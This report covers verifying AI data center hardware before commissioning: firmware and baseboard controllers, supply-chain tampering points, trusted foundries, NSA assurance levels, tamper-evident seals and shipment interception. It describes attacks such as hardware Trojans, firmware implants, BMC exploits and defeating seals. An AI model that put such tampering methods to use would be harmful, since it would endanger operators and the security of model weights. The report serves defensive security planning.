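# Verifying AI Cluster Hardware and Firmware Before It Is Switched On

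## The hardware of an AI cluster and where it can be altered

An AI cluster is a large group of computers, wired together to work on a single job, that trains AI models or runs them for users. Its operator buys nearly all of it from other companies. Firms in many countries make the parts, and others assemble and ship them. Any of these firms, or a spy inside one, could alter something. Hardware verification is the search for such alterations and for mislabeled parts. The natural time to do it is just before commissioning, the acceptance step after which installed hardware may run real workloads.

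An intruder's main target is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which can be copied and run elsewhere. The American research institute RAND focused its 2024 study of AI security on weights because whoever takes them gets the product of the whole investment and can abuse it almost without restraint. Other intruders might prefer sabotage, such as introducing small errors that spoil a training run, or might want to be able to shut the site down when they choose. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to risk in custom chips for defense systems, ranks effects by their value to the attacker. Disabling or subverting a system ranks highest, followed by planting a weakness for later use. A vague loss of performance, which the attacker can only hope will matter, ranks lowest.

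### What arrives at the loading dock

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones: computation, storage, user access, and management. The accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, sit in the computation zone and often arrive in racks of thin trays. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72 is one such rack, with 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays. According to GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, each compute tray holds two host processors, four accelerators with up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, and five drive bays. It also has eight 800-gigabit network ports, two more ports on a card with its own processors, and a separate, slow port for management.

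Almost everything in the delivery carries firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and controls it below the operating system.

| Component | What it does | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator board | Does the bulk of the arithmetic | Yes, for the chips and for the board's own management controller |
| Host processor and motherboard | Runs the operating system and feeds the accelerators | Yes: the start-up program (BIOS or UEFI) and small programmable logic chips |
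| Memory | Holds data and weights during work | Little beyond stored settings |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets staff control the server remotely | Yes, amounting to a small operating system |
| Network cards | Move data between servers | Yes |
| Switches | Join accelerators within a rack, and racks to each other | Yes, often with a BMC and BIOS of their own |
| Drives | Store data, software and weights | Yes |
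| Optical modules | Turn electrical signals into light for longer links | Usually a small control program |
| Power and cooling controllers | Keep the equipment running and within safe temperatures | Yes |

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware entries for a single server with eight accelerators, including code for Broadcom's switch chips, Delta's power supplies and Micron's drives. An operator with a thousand of these servers has more than twenty thousand pieces of firmware to account for in the servers alone. The switches that connect accelerators within a rack need their own BMC, BIOS and logic-chip firmware, according to NVIDIA's switch manual. The company's software list for an older rack also includes NVIDIA firmware for the power shelves.

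The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that works even when the server is switched off. An administrator or an intruder can use it to replace firmware, change how the machine starts, and operate its keyboard and screen from another building. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's own attack researchers, warns that a captured BMC can give lasting access to a whole fleet of machines, often in ways that are difficult or even impossible to detect. The BMC is also connected to a management network, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists such networks among the routes by which stolen model weights could leave a building.

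The NSA advises against checking only the accelerators and skipping the cheap parts. A component that manages power distribution may be simple, but its subversion could be catastrophic. The agency's rule for networked parts is that none should get a lower level of assurance than another part with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. In a rack designed to work as one machine, that rule applies to nearly every part.

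### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With modern hashing methods, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An inspector can therefore compare a few dozen characters instead of millions, if the correct hash came from a reliable source.

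A digital signature deals with that last condition. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The maker can publish the public key because it does not help anyone forge signatures.

A device that checks its own firmware has to start from a part it cannot check, called its root of trust. The device's other security checks rest on the assumption that this part works correctly. It is typically a small amount of code and a key, fixed in the silicon. In a process called secure boot, that code runs first when the device powers on and checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Without secure boot and signed updates, an attacker who reaches the firmware storage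 can install malicious code that survives every restart, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that high-end accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 already have these protections in some form.

A valid signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but the firmware may still be bad. A thief with the maker's private key can sign anything. Chips hold secret keys too, and whoever extracts the key from a chip that reports its own location can fake that location (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Some components called roots of trust can also be updated. The DGX B300 has separate root-of-trust chips for its BMC and its BIOS, and NVIDIA issues firmware updates for those chips, each taking about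 half a minute to install.

### From chip design to the first update

NVIDIA says the production of Vera Rubin involves more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Many parties handle an accelerator server before it leaves such a network.

The hardware can first be altered while the chip is being designed. Designers license finished blocks of circuitry from other firms, and a dishonest supplier could hide a fault in one. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) develops such an attack, in which a supplier or factory alters the circuits that multiply and add so that they wear out early. The sabotaged chip is meant to pass the designer's final tests and later make errors when running models, which would look like ordinary aging.

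A foundry (TSMC, for Vera Rubin) then prints the circuit on silicon. Someone there who controlled the printing patterns could add a small circuit that stays idle until it receives a chosen input, then gives access to protected memory and, through it, the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI sites, warns that such a hardware backdoor can bypass all other security mechanisms.

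Packaging firms join the processor and its memory on a common base. Amkor and SPIL do this work for NVIDIA, and King Yuan Electronics has tested the company's chips for more than two decades, according to NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). If the maker writes secret keys into its chips at this point, a corrupt technician could copy them. An attacker could later use the copied keys to connect a doctored device as if it were a genuine chip, and wait to receive the AI model's weights.

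During board assembly, a worker or whoever programmed the assembly machine could add a chip on the wires between the BMC and its stored firmware. Where the signature checks are weak, that chip could change the code as the BMC loads it and give an attacker remote control of the server. Integrators such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Foxconn and Wistron then build the boards into finished servers and load firmware. Altered firmware in the network cards, for example, could corrupt a small share of the data that passes between accelerators, which would harm the training run without an obvious cause.

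Tampering during shipping or storage takes far less skill. A thief in a warehouse can swap a network card for a lookalike that copies traffic, including model weights. During installation, contractors connect equipment that the server makers never handled, and IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems among the things an attacker could tamper with beforehand. A hidden stop command in a coolant controller would be enough to cause a shutdown, because trays like GIGABYTE's rely on liquid cooling alone.

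The last opportunity to alter the cluster recurs for as long as it runs, because operators regularly install new firmware, partly to fix security holes. The DGX B300 update, for example, fixes security holes in the accelerator tray. An attacker with a manufacturer's signing key could send out an update that every root of trust would accept, leaving thousands of machines unable to start.

These attacks differ greatly in the effort they require. The NSA's easiest class takes at most about six person-years of expert work, with public tools and one available point of access. A harder class takes up to 50 person-years, and the hardest requires a state to make the attack a national priority. A foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain counts as an available point of access. By that measure, a commercial AI server is easy to reach, although the agency wrote its criteria for defense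 chips rather than for goods made in 30 countries.

An attacker has to consider which machines an alteration will reach, as well as its price. A change made at the foundry may end up in every customer's machines, where the attacker has little control over it and someone may well discover it, whereas hardware swapped in a warehouse reaches one known buyer. A spy service that wants one particular cluster would probably start near the end of the supply chain, which is a reason for inspectors not to spend all their effort on the foundry.

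### Four problems under one name

"Compromised hardware" can mean four quite different things, and a check that catches one of them may be useless against the others.

A counterfeit is a part sold under a false description: a copy, a reject, or a used chip with a new label. The seller usually wants money, and the usual harm is early failure, but a spy can also use counterfeits. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, rates swapping a device for an identical-looking fake as easier than altering circuits and equally effective. A fake normally lacks the genuine device's secret key, so a cryptographic identity check should expose it.

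An implant is a component, circuit or piece of firmware that someone secretly adds to gain access or control. Everything around it may be genuine, and the accelerators next to it will pass any identity check. An added component may show up on an X-ray or when inspectors compare the board with a photograph of a clean one, and added firmware changes the hash of the firmware image.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Inspecting the board and checking the firmware hash won't reveal it, because neither the board nor the firmware has changed. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a Trojan in an accelerator could corrupt models, insert backdoors into them or extract information. Finding one requires examining the silicon or observing abnormal behavior in the chip.

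Genuine firmware can have exploitable flaws even if no one has tampered with it. The NVIDIA researchers analyzed BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which many server makers use, and found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One let them run their own code during login, before the BMC had checked any password. They also found that the BMC could write directly to the memory chip holding the host's start-up settings, which let them turn secure boot off. The vendor received the details and could issue patches. But the flaws were in the firmware as shipped, so an inspector who compared the installed firmware with the official release would have found a perfect match. Anyone who verifies firmware therefore needs a list of known flaws as well as a list of known-good hashes.

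### Why the check comes before commissioning

Until commissioning, the cluster holds very little worth stealing, because no weights are on the drives and no training run is under way. If an inspector finds a rogue chip at that point, the operator sends back a tray and loses some time, but if the same chip turns up six months later, the operator has to assume that the weights have been stolen, which replacing the hardware can't undo. Some mistakes are also harder to fix once the building is finished. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become stranded assets because nobody can retrofit them to the security they need.

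A clean inspection before the cluster is switched on does not cover replacement boards or firmware updates installed months later. It may also miss a Trojan that stays inactive until it is triggered.

No government appears to license large AI clusters on condition of such checks. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is voluntary guidance, and it leaves the supply chain, power and cooling to a separate effort. The final version may become part of government purchasing terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, but those terms would bind the government's suppliers, not everyone who builds a cluster.

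A license could draw on five approaches: vetted makers, sealed custody with records of every component, attestation (signed reports from devices on the firmware they run), physical inspection, and containment of hardware that may be compromised despite these measures. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that, at least for chip production, no single technique protects well enough, and it argues for several layers, with the most assurance for the most critical chips.

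## Vetted manufacturers and the Pentagon's trusted foundries

A buyer can't look inside every chip, but can choose who makes it. Vetted manufacturing gives the buyer some reason to trust a chip because people with security clearances design, make, package and test it in guarded plants. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has bought some of its most sensitive chips this way since 2004. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), accredits the suppliers. DMEA's web page *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a component, and the definition does not include testing the component itself.

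A government that licensed AI clusters could copy the Pentagon's trusted foundry program and require that the clusters' accelerators be made in accredited plants. This would help only if vetting personnel protects the chips and at least one accredited plant can make accelerators.

### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

In October 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure a supply of trusted chips. Chipmaking was moving to Asia, and defense officials feared that foreign suppliers would give adversaries more chances to insert malicious code or copy secret designs. The Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program the next year. They signed a sole-source contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could meet their need for advanced chips, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress (Mak 2015, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*).

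Renting space in a commercial plant was much cheaper than building one. An advanced plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more a year to run. The military wanted small numbers of unusual chips, sometimes for decades, and had little influence on a market that depended on consumer electronics.

In 2006 the program began to take in makers of older chips, and by August 2014 it had 64 suppliers, but only 16 of them, including IBM, could fabricate chips. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. GAO counted anything at 90 nanometers or below as leading-edge, though Intel was by then bringing out processors at 14. Even under that broad definition, IBM was the only supplier whose leading-edge technology met the Pentagon's needs, and industry officials told GAO that defense contractors hardly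 used the others.

Two months later, IBM announced that it would hand its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, as the Air Force's chief scientist notes in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). The transfer was completed in July 2015, and GAO found no near-term alternative. The Pentagon's strategy had covered malicious content and leaked secrets, but not the loss of its only advanced supplier. A Pentagon advisory board had urged action on future supply ten years earlier.

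The Pentagon stayed with GlobalFoundries and in September 2023 gave it a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. The company is foreign-owned, and the NSA treats such suppliers as an easy way for adversaries to get into the supply chain, so the program has to rely on its clearances and outside oversight for protection.

### What accreditation covers

DMEA accredits suppliers for particular services, including chip design, making masks (the stencils for printing circuits), wafer fabrication, packaging, testing and brokering. According to Mak, a supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff, and must keep a documented chain of custody, prevent tampering and reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat of disruption to its supply. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

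Secret chips do not need a separate fabrication line; most of the security measures are added to an ordinary one. In Coleman's examples of what classified work could involve, designers use a classified network, cleared staff watch over the masks and wafers, and packaging takes place in a secure room.

DoD Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), is the rule that requires customers to use these suppliers. It covers national security systems and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, including their spare parts. Any chip in them that is custom-designed and custom-made, or tailored to a military use, must come from an accredited supplier. If no such supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency concerned can approve another after weighing the risks.

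Standard commercial chips are exempt from that requirement. For critical ones, the instruction calls for intelligence analysis of the supplier, testing, and a level of assurance suited to the chip's function. NVIDIA accelerators are standard commercial products, so if the Pentagon built an AI cluster from NVIDIA's catalog, its strictest sourcing rule would not apply to the accelerators. A license that required accredited accelerators would therefore be stricter than the military's rules for itself. The exemption is broad, since Coleman reports that the vast majority of chips in military systems are off-the-shelf parts and that programs order custom chips only as a last resort.

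### The 2023 review: trusting people or trusting data

The main alternative to using a trusted foundry is to have the chip made at an unaccredited plant and protect it in other ways. This approach grew out of the military's next GPS receiver, which needed a chip that no accredited plant could make. The Pentagon's acquisition office refused to waive the accreditation rule, and the program's managers then argued that other protections would be enough. One was to leave military features out of the design and load them after manufacture, so that the plant would see nothing secret. The managers took more than two years to win approval.

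The approach that followed has the name "quantifiable assurance", and it relies on records that chip plants already keep. A modern plant measures its work closely, because small deviations spoil chips, and an outside reviewer can search the same records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay may mean that someone took a batch aside. A batch that went through different treatment from its neighbors deserves a second look, and a plant that made more chips than the customer ordered may be copying the design. (The Pentagon's research and engineering office presented the method as "zero trust", which starts from the assumption that any chip might be compromised.)

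In July 2022 a congressional committee said the data method was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. The Pentagon had said it could not plan a transition until someone proved that the data method was at least as protective as the foundries. The committee thought this requirement was impossible to meet because nobody can prove any security model. It ordered an independent review from Coleman.

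Coleman gathered a panel of 27 experts from government, defense contractors, chip companies and universities. They heard classified briefings and reached a consensus, but some had a stake in the outcome. Microsoft and Intel each had an employee on the panel. Microsoft led the Pentagon's pilot of the data method, and two of the three pilot chips used an Intel process. GlobalFoundries gave a briefing but had no one on the panel.

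The panel concluded that a trusted foundry mainly prevents unauthorized people from seeing classified information in a chip. By itself, it provides no other assurance. The program assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice keeps the chips free of alterations. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it.

The operator of an AI cluster wants to know whether someone has altered the accelerators. The operator did not design them and has no secrets in their circuits, so keeping outsiders away from the design helps only indirectly, by making an attack harder to plan.

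The panel also found that "quantifiable assurance", the name of the rival approach, is a misnomer, because nobody can measure assurance and reviewers can only weigh evidence. It recommended "assurance cases", documents that state a claim about a chip, the argument and evidence for it, and every assumption behind it, so that an auditor can challenge each part. A license could require an assurance case, but not a numerical score such as 99 percent trustworthiness.

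The experts then judged where in its life a custom military chip is most at risk, given the protections available in 2023.

| Stage | Risk that someone alters the chip | Risk that secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the military program |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the military program |
| Making the masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Fabricating the wafers | Medium to low | Low |
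| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the military program |

These ratings are based on expert judgment, not a count of attacks. The panel thought a successful alteration would have serious consequences at any of these stages, so the ratings differ according to how likely one is. It found that an attacker would find it very hard to change the chip or the process unnoticed in an advanced plant. Yet past efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers and had done little for the stages at greatest risk. The panel said repeatedly that further spending on masks and wafers should not be the priority.

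That conclusion does not refute the draft SL5 standard's warning that a backdoor from the foundry could bypass every other protection, but it does suggest that paying for an accredited foundry should not be the first priority for anyone with a limited security budget.

### Why the panel wanted both

The data method also had problems in 2023. The pilot covered two chips designed by BAE and one by Raytheon, and tested the method only against the NSA's lowest level of threat. It left out packaging, which the panel rated high-risk. Fewer than four full-time staff worked on it for the government. The design teams and foundries delivered the data the government asked for, nearly all of which they already recorded in normal work, but formats varied and reviewers had to compare files by hand. Some makers of chip-design software wanted a non-disclosure agreement before anyone could see their tools'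 output. In the GPS project, reviewers received designs with key licensed blocks missing, which limited their ability to rebuild and check the designs.

In the pilot, the records revealed inconsistencies and vulnerabilities that had gone undetected. But the method depends on foundries agreeing to share their records and on those records being accurate, and a corrupt foundry could falsify its own.

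Defenders of trusted foundries can point to these weaknesses, and the panel largely agreed with them that the two methods complement each other. It called the contest between them a false dichotomy. Production data may expose a batch that a cleared worker has tampered with, which a clearance can't do. But no amount of data satisfies a law that only cleared citizens may see a classified design. The age of the plant matters too. Old plants have little automation, so the data method adds little there and the staff matter more. Advanced plants are already highly automated, and forcing clearance-based controls on them would cost a lot for little benefit. (Estimates for adding a classified layer to a commercial plant ran from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without further analysis.)

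The panel proposed that every buyer start from good commercial practice, with the option to add data checks and then a layer for export-controlled or classified work. It singled out one trusted-foundry practice for wider use, in which independent assessors work alongside the supplier and check compliance. This practice seems easier to transfer to AI hardware than the clearance requirement, because an assessor can work in a plant whose staff hold no American clearance.

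The Pentagon has since moved in this direction. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Instruction 5200.50, 2025) lets DoD agencies meet their needs with accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or other risk-based methods that agency heads approve. Agencies must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. The instruction drops the word "quantifiable". The evidence to consider includes security features, test results, measures against counterfeits and the use of an accredited supplier, whose vetting was once the whole basis of trust.

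### The NSA's three levels of assurance

A buyer still has to decide how much evidence is enough. For defense chips, the NSA uses a three-level scale based on the damage to the country if the whole system failed or were subverted. At Level 1, the government loses some capability, but essential military operations continue. At Level 2, the consequences are grave, but backups exist and the failure does not spread across many systems. Level 3 is for systems whose failure might threaten the government's existence or quickly cripple the military's overall readiness.

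Individual parts can then have a lower level than the system. In a Level 3 system, a part stays at Level 3 if its failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. It drops to Level 2 if the damage would be tolerable and to Level 1 if the damage would be negligible. The NSA's rule on unfiltered connections limits these reductions. In an AI server, the rule would probably keep the baseboard management controller at the same level as the accelerators.

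Each level includes the threats from the levels below it. A Level 1 system has to resist attacks that are cheap and give the attacker dependable control. Level 2 adds attacks that cost more and attacks that only create a weakness for later use. Level 3 adds attacks that need a national effort, and even "blind" attacks, which hit many devices at once with effects the attacker can't steer. The most important systems therefore have to guard against even the least likely attacks. The reasoning is that a small chance of a catastrophe justifies the expense, whereas an ordinary system should spend its budget on likely attacks.

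The NSA criteria class a single uncleared American with access to the supply chain as an easy way in, and a single cleared American as a difficult one, along with a computer network with no outside connection and a shipping method approved for Secret equipment. But a Level 2 system has to withstand an attacker who has obtained one of these difficult points, and a Level 3 system an attacker who has several, so the agency assumes that a determined state can recruit a cleared person. A footnote adds that the government has no specific means of judging whether someone is likely to commit sabotage, and that redundancy, such as having a second person check the work, is an equally valid safeguard. Because the NSA helped found the program, its position badly weakens the case for relying on vetted people alone.

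The scale measures harm to the US government, so a private AI cluster has no obvious place on it. The attacker a cluster must withstand is a better guide to the level it needs. RAND's Security Level 5 means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The NSA describes a Level 3 attacker in similar terms, as one backed by a nation's directed effort. An operator aiming for Security Level 5 would therefore need Level 3 assurance in its critical chips.

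### The August 2026 guidance for custom chips

Official Level 3 guidance for custom chips does not exist yet. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices at all three levels for one family of parts, chips that the buyer can reconfigure after purchase. On August 25, 2026, the agency published its first two reports on chips designed for a single purpose, known as ASICs. One is a catalog of threats and the other covers Level 1. An NSA text in IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* describes 18 categories of threat, including tampering with design requirements, IT systems, design software and licensed circuit blocks. Separate reports on Levels 2 and 3 will follow.

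Rambus, a chip-security company that sells products in this field, has published a detailed summary of the Level 1 report. According to Rambus, the report begins with the existing rule that programs use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. It then recommends extra checks for any step outside an accredited process, from the first design requirements through wafer production, testing and packaging to delivery. This approach includes the views of both camps of 2023, since it uses vetted manufacturers where they exist and relies on evidence elsewhere.

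The report's scope seriously limits its usefulness for AI. It mainly addresses packages with a single die (one piece of silicon). Multi-chip modules and 3D packages are outside its primary scope, although some of the advice may still apply to them. The report also leaves out the firmware and software that run on the chip. According to Rambus, combined packages are a harder problem because the pieces may come from different suppliers and foundries, and once packaged together they exchange information and may use each other's resources. A buyer can therefore have good evidence for every piece without knowing whether the whole package is secure.

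### Could an accelerator come from an accredited plant?

Leading accelerators are multi-die packages of a type that the NSA's report mostly does not cover. NVIDIA's Rubin joins two large processor dies to stacks of memory made by different companies than the processor dies. Vetting the processor's foundry would leave the memory plants and the packaging firms unvetted.

The accredited foundry could not make the processor either. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process on March 31, 2023, and at the time of Coleman's review there was no plan to accredit anything more advanced. NVIDIA sold a 12-nanometer accelerator, the V100, in 2017, while TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometer project in 2018. An operator that insisted on an accredited plant in 2023 would have had to accept chips several generations old, and would have needed far more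 of them and far more electricity to do the same work.

Private companies generally can't use the program. DMEA presents it as guaranteed access for US government users, whose orders are typically small. An AI company could place a normal commercial order with GlobalFoundries, but the government's access contracts would not cover that order. Before a license could require accredited accelerators, the government would need to open the program to private buyers and find a plant that could supply the accelerators.

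The most advanced US plants have improved considerably since 2023. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for government use. A year later the government counted money from that program toward its purchase of about a tenth of Intel. Intel began production on its newest process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025, so the government may get a trusted source of chips close to the leading edge. But Secure Enclave does not serve private AI companies, and NVIDIA could not simply move Rubin to Intel, because changing foundries requires redoing much of a chip's physical design.

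TSMC's Arizona plant makes chips closer to what AI companies buy. In October 2025 it showed its first wafer for Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before Rubin. But being in Arizona does not make the plant accredited or give its commercial customers cleared staff or government assessors. The wafer also still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Coleman's panel ranked the risks correctly, packaging is one of the riskiest steps, and fabrication, which the industry moved to the United States first, is one of the safest.

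In 2022 the NSA listed best-practice guides for off-the-shelf chips, at all three levels, as available or anticipated. Its publication list, which runs to August 2026, includes none of them. An accelerator buyer who wants to follow official advice therefore has to adapt guidance written for other kinds of chips.

Vetting may reach circuit board makers sooner than makers of advanced chips. The law firm Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* describes an early consultation on certifying the makers of boards for defense systems. The Pentagon asked whether two industry standards, IPC-1791 and IPC-1782, could together meet the security requirements in Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2020. It also asked what share of commercial IT vendors' defense sales the rule would affect. Server boards are easier to build than 3-nanometer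 chips, and many more companies can make them, so a license could require vetted board makers without cutting operators off from current accelerators.

For the accelerators, production records and independent assessors look more practical than clearances. NVIDIA, TSMC and the packaging firms would have to cooperate, and the Pentagon's pilot showed how reluctant companies are to share designs and data. But the Pentagon had little bargaining power because its orders are so small. The largest AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing equipment, so if their licenses depended on these records, their suppliers would have a strong reason to provide them.

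## Sealed shipping, custody and component records

Vetted plants and production records protect a server only until it leaves the factory. It then passes through trucks, airports, customs sheds and warehouses, handled by people without clearance from many different firms. Sealed shipping is meant to keep genuine hardware genuine along the way by requiring a signature at every hand-over and ensuring that nobody can open the server without leaving a trace. The buyer can then know who had the server at each moment and tell on arrival whether any of them opened it, without having to trust everyone on the route.

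Sealed shipping guards against some of the cheapest attacks, such as swapping a card in a warehouse, but not against a chip that was already bad when the factory packed it. A signed list of the parts inside each machine lets buyers check for swaps even if every seal is intact.

### From the packing line to the loading dock

A seal leaves evidence that someone has opened a container or server but, unlike a lock, does not delay them. It may be a numbered bolt through a container door, a cable, or an adhesive label across the lid of a server. Tamper-evident packaging uses tape or film that tears or changes appearance when peeled. Each seal needs its own number, because otherwise an intruder could cut it off and fit an identical one. Serialized labels serve a similar purpose for the goods by linking each box and chassis to the paperwork.

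Escorts travel with the most sensitive shipments, preferably in pairs, so that bribing one person is not enough. A location tracker can reveal an unplanned stop, but it reports only its own position, even after someone moves it to a different crate. A chassis-intrusion switch sits under the server's lid and records that someone has lifted it. The switch needs battery power to work in transit and may miss an intruder who uses another opening.

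At the loading dock, inspectors compare the shipment with the shipper's records. They check the seal numbers and, ideally, photographs of the seals, then compare the times in the custody log with the tracker's route. The serial number on the box should match those on the chassis, in the order, and in the machine's memory. The shipper has to send its records separately from the goods, because anyone who replaces the seals could also replace a list of seal numbers packed in the crate.

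### The seal tests at Los Alamos and Argonne

Roger Johnston led a team that spent years breaking seals for the US government, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. By the team's definition, defeating a seal means opening the container and closing it again, with the old seal or a fake one, so that nobody notices. An early study covered 94 types of seal, and Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that they had learned to defeat all of them. The team later extended the work to 244 types. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave these results for attacks by one person with simple tools:

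| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise an attack that works | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More than half of these seals were in use for critical purposes, and 19 percent played some role in tracking nuclear material. Expensive seals were hardly better. Prices differed by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second to the time an attack took.

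Packaging did no better in a test at a 2006 conference on seals. A college student on the team opened and reclosed packages using simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection specialists tried to identify the ones she had opened. Their answers were statistically no better than random guessing.

The table leaves out getting time alone with the crate, which is the hardest part of some thefts. Johnston's team did not conclude that seals are useless. It holds that defeating a seal is mostly a matter of fooling people, so a seal is only as good as the routine around it: who buys and stores the seals, who fits them, how someone checks them, and what happens to the old ones. An intruder who can take a blank seal from an unlocked drawer doesn't need to pick the one on the crate. Johnston and Warner say most of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, but inspectors have to know how the seal fails,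 look for the likely attacks and practice on real examples. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, adds that every seal can be defeated and none is best for every use.

That reply is persuasive, but it expects a lot from loading dock staff. The 71 people in the packaging test were already specialists, and their general experience did not help them. A license that only required "tamper-evident seals" would therefore achieve little. It would have to specify which seal to use, require photographs from the factory, and have inspectors train on samples that have been opened and repaired.

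The team also proposed better seals. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, and in the meantime the intruder can repair the damage. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, in which a small device inside the container holds a secret number and erases it when the container opens. An intruder who recloses the container can't restore the number because he never knew it. The parts for one prototype, a seal for truck cargo, cost $15. The team held patents on some of the designs, so it was not a neutral judge, but it was frank about drawbacks such as battery life, false alarms and the need to protect the secret numbers. It also complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

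Chip designers have since taken up the same principle. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a sealed enclosure around each AI chip that would wipe the chip's secret keys if anyone tampered with it. They designed it to let states verify how others use their chips, but it would also reveal tampering during shipping, because a chip that had lost its keys could not prove its identity on arrival. Operators cannot order such a chip today. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

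### Interception on the way to the customer

The NSA carried out the best-documented case of tampering in transit, and it now advises buyers on how to detect such tampering. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from an internal NSA newsletter that became public in May 2014, describes how the agency diverted shipments of network equipment to a secret location. Staff there carefully opened the packages, put beacons into the devices, repacked them and sent them on to the buyer. The NSA counted these operations among its hacking unit's most productive because they gave it a way into networks that were otherwise hard to reach.

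One of the devices was bound for Syria's state telecom company, for use in the country's internet backbone. Its beacon made contact after several months. According to a passage reproduced in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015), the NSA then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network, which it had never been able to exploit, ran over the same backbone. By then the device was in service, and the buyer had missed its best chance of finding the implant.

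Photographs showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box, and Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in a letter that Scuiletti (2014) reported. The disclosure gave Cisco little to fix, because the company concluded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document identified no specific products, no technique for adding the implants and no new vulnerability. In 2015 Cisco offered to ship equipment to addresses unconnected with the real customer. This may defeat someone who watches for parcels with a certain name on them, but not a spy who can read Cisco's order records. It also doesn't suit large AI clusters, because several hundred racks of servers cannot be delivered discreetly to any address.

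An interception like this takes a government's resources, but Johnston's student could follow the basic steps of opening the package and closing it so that nobody notices. The detour might still show up in a custody record as unexplained hours between two signatures, unless the shipping firm cooperated with the government.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers diverting them to China. The authorities put trackers only in shipments under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation, 2025). Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller (Fortune, 2025). They were usually in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers, but Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*,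 notes that some were inside the servers. People in the supply chain knew about the trackers but not who put them in or at what point on the route, according to the Reuters text in BusinessDay.

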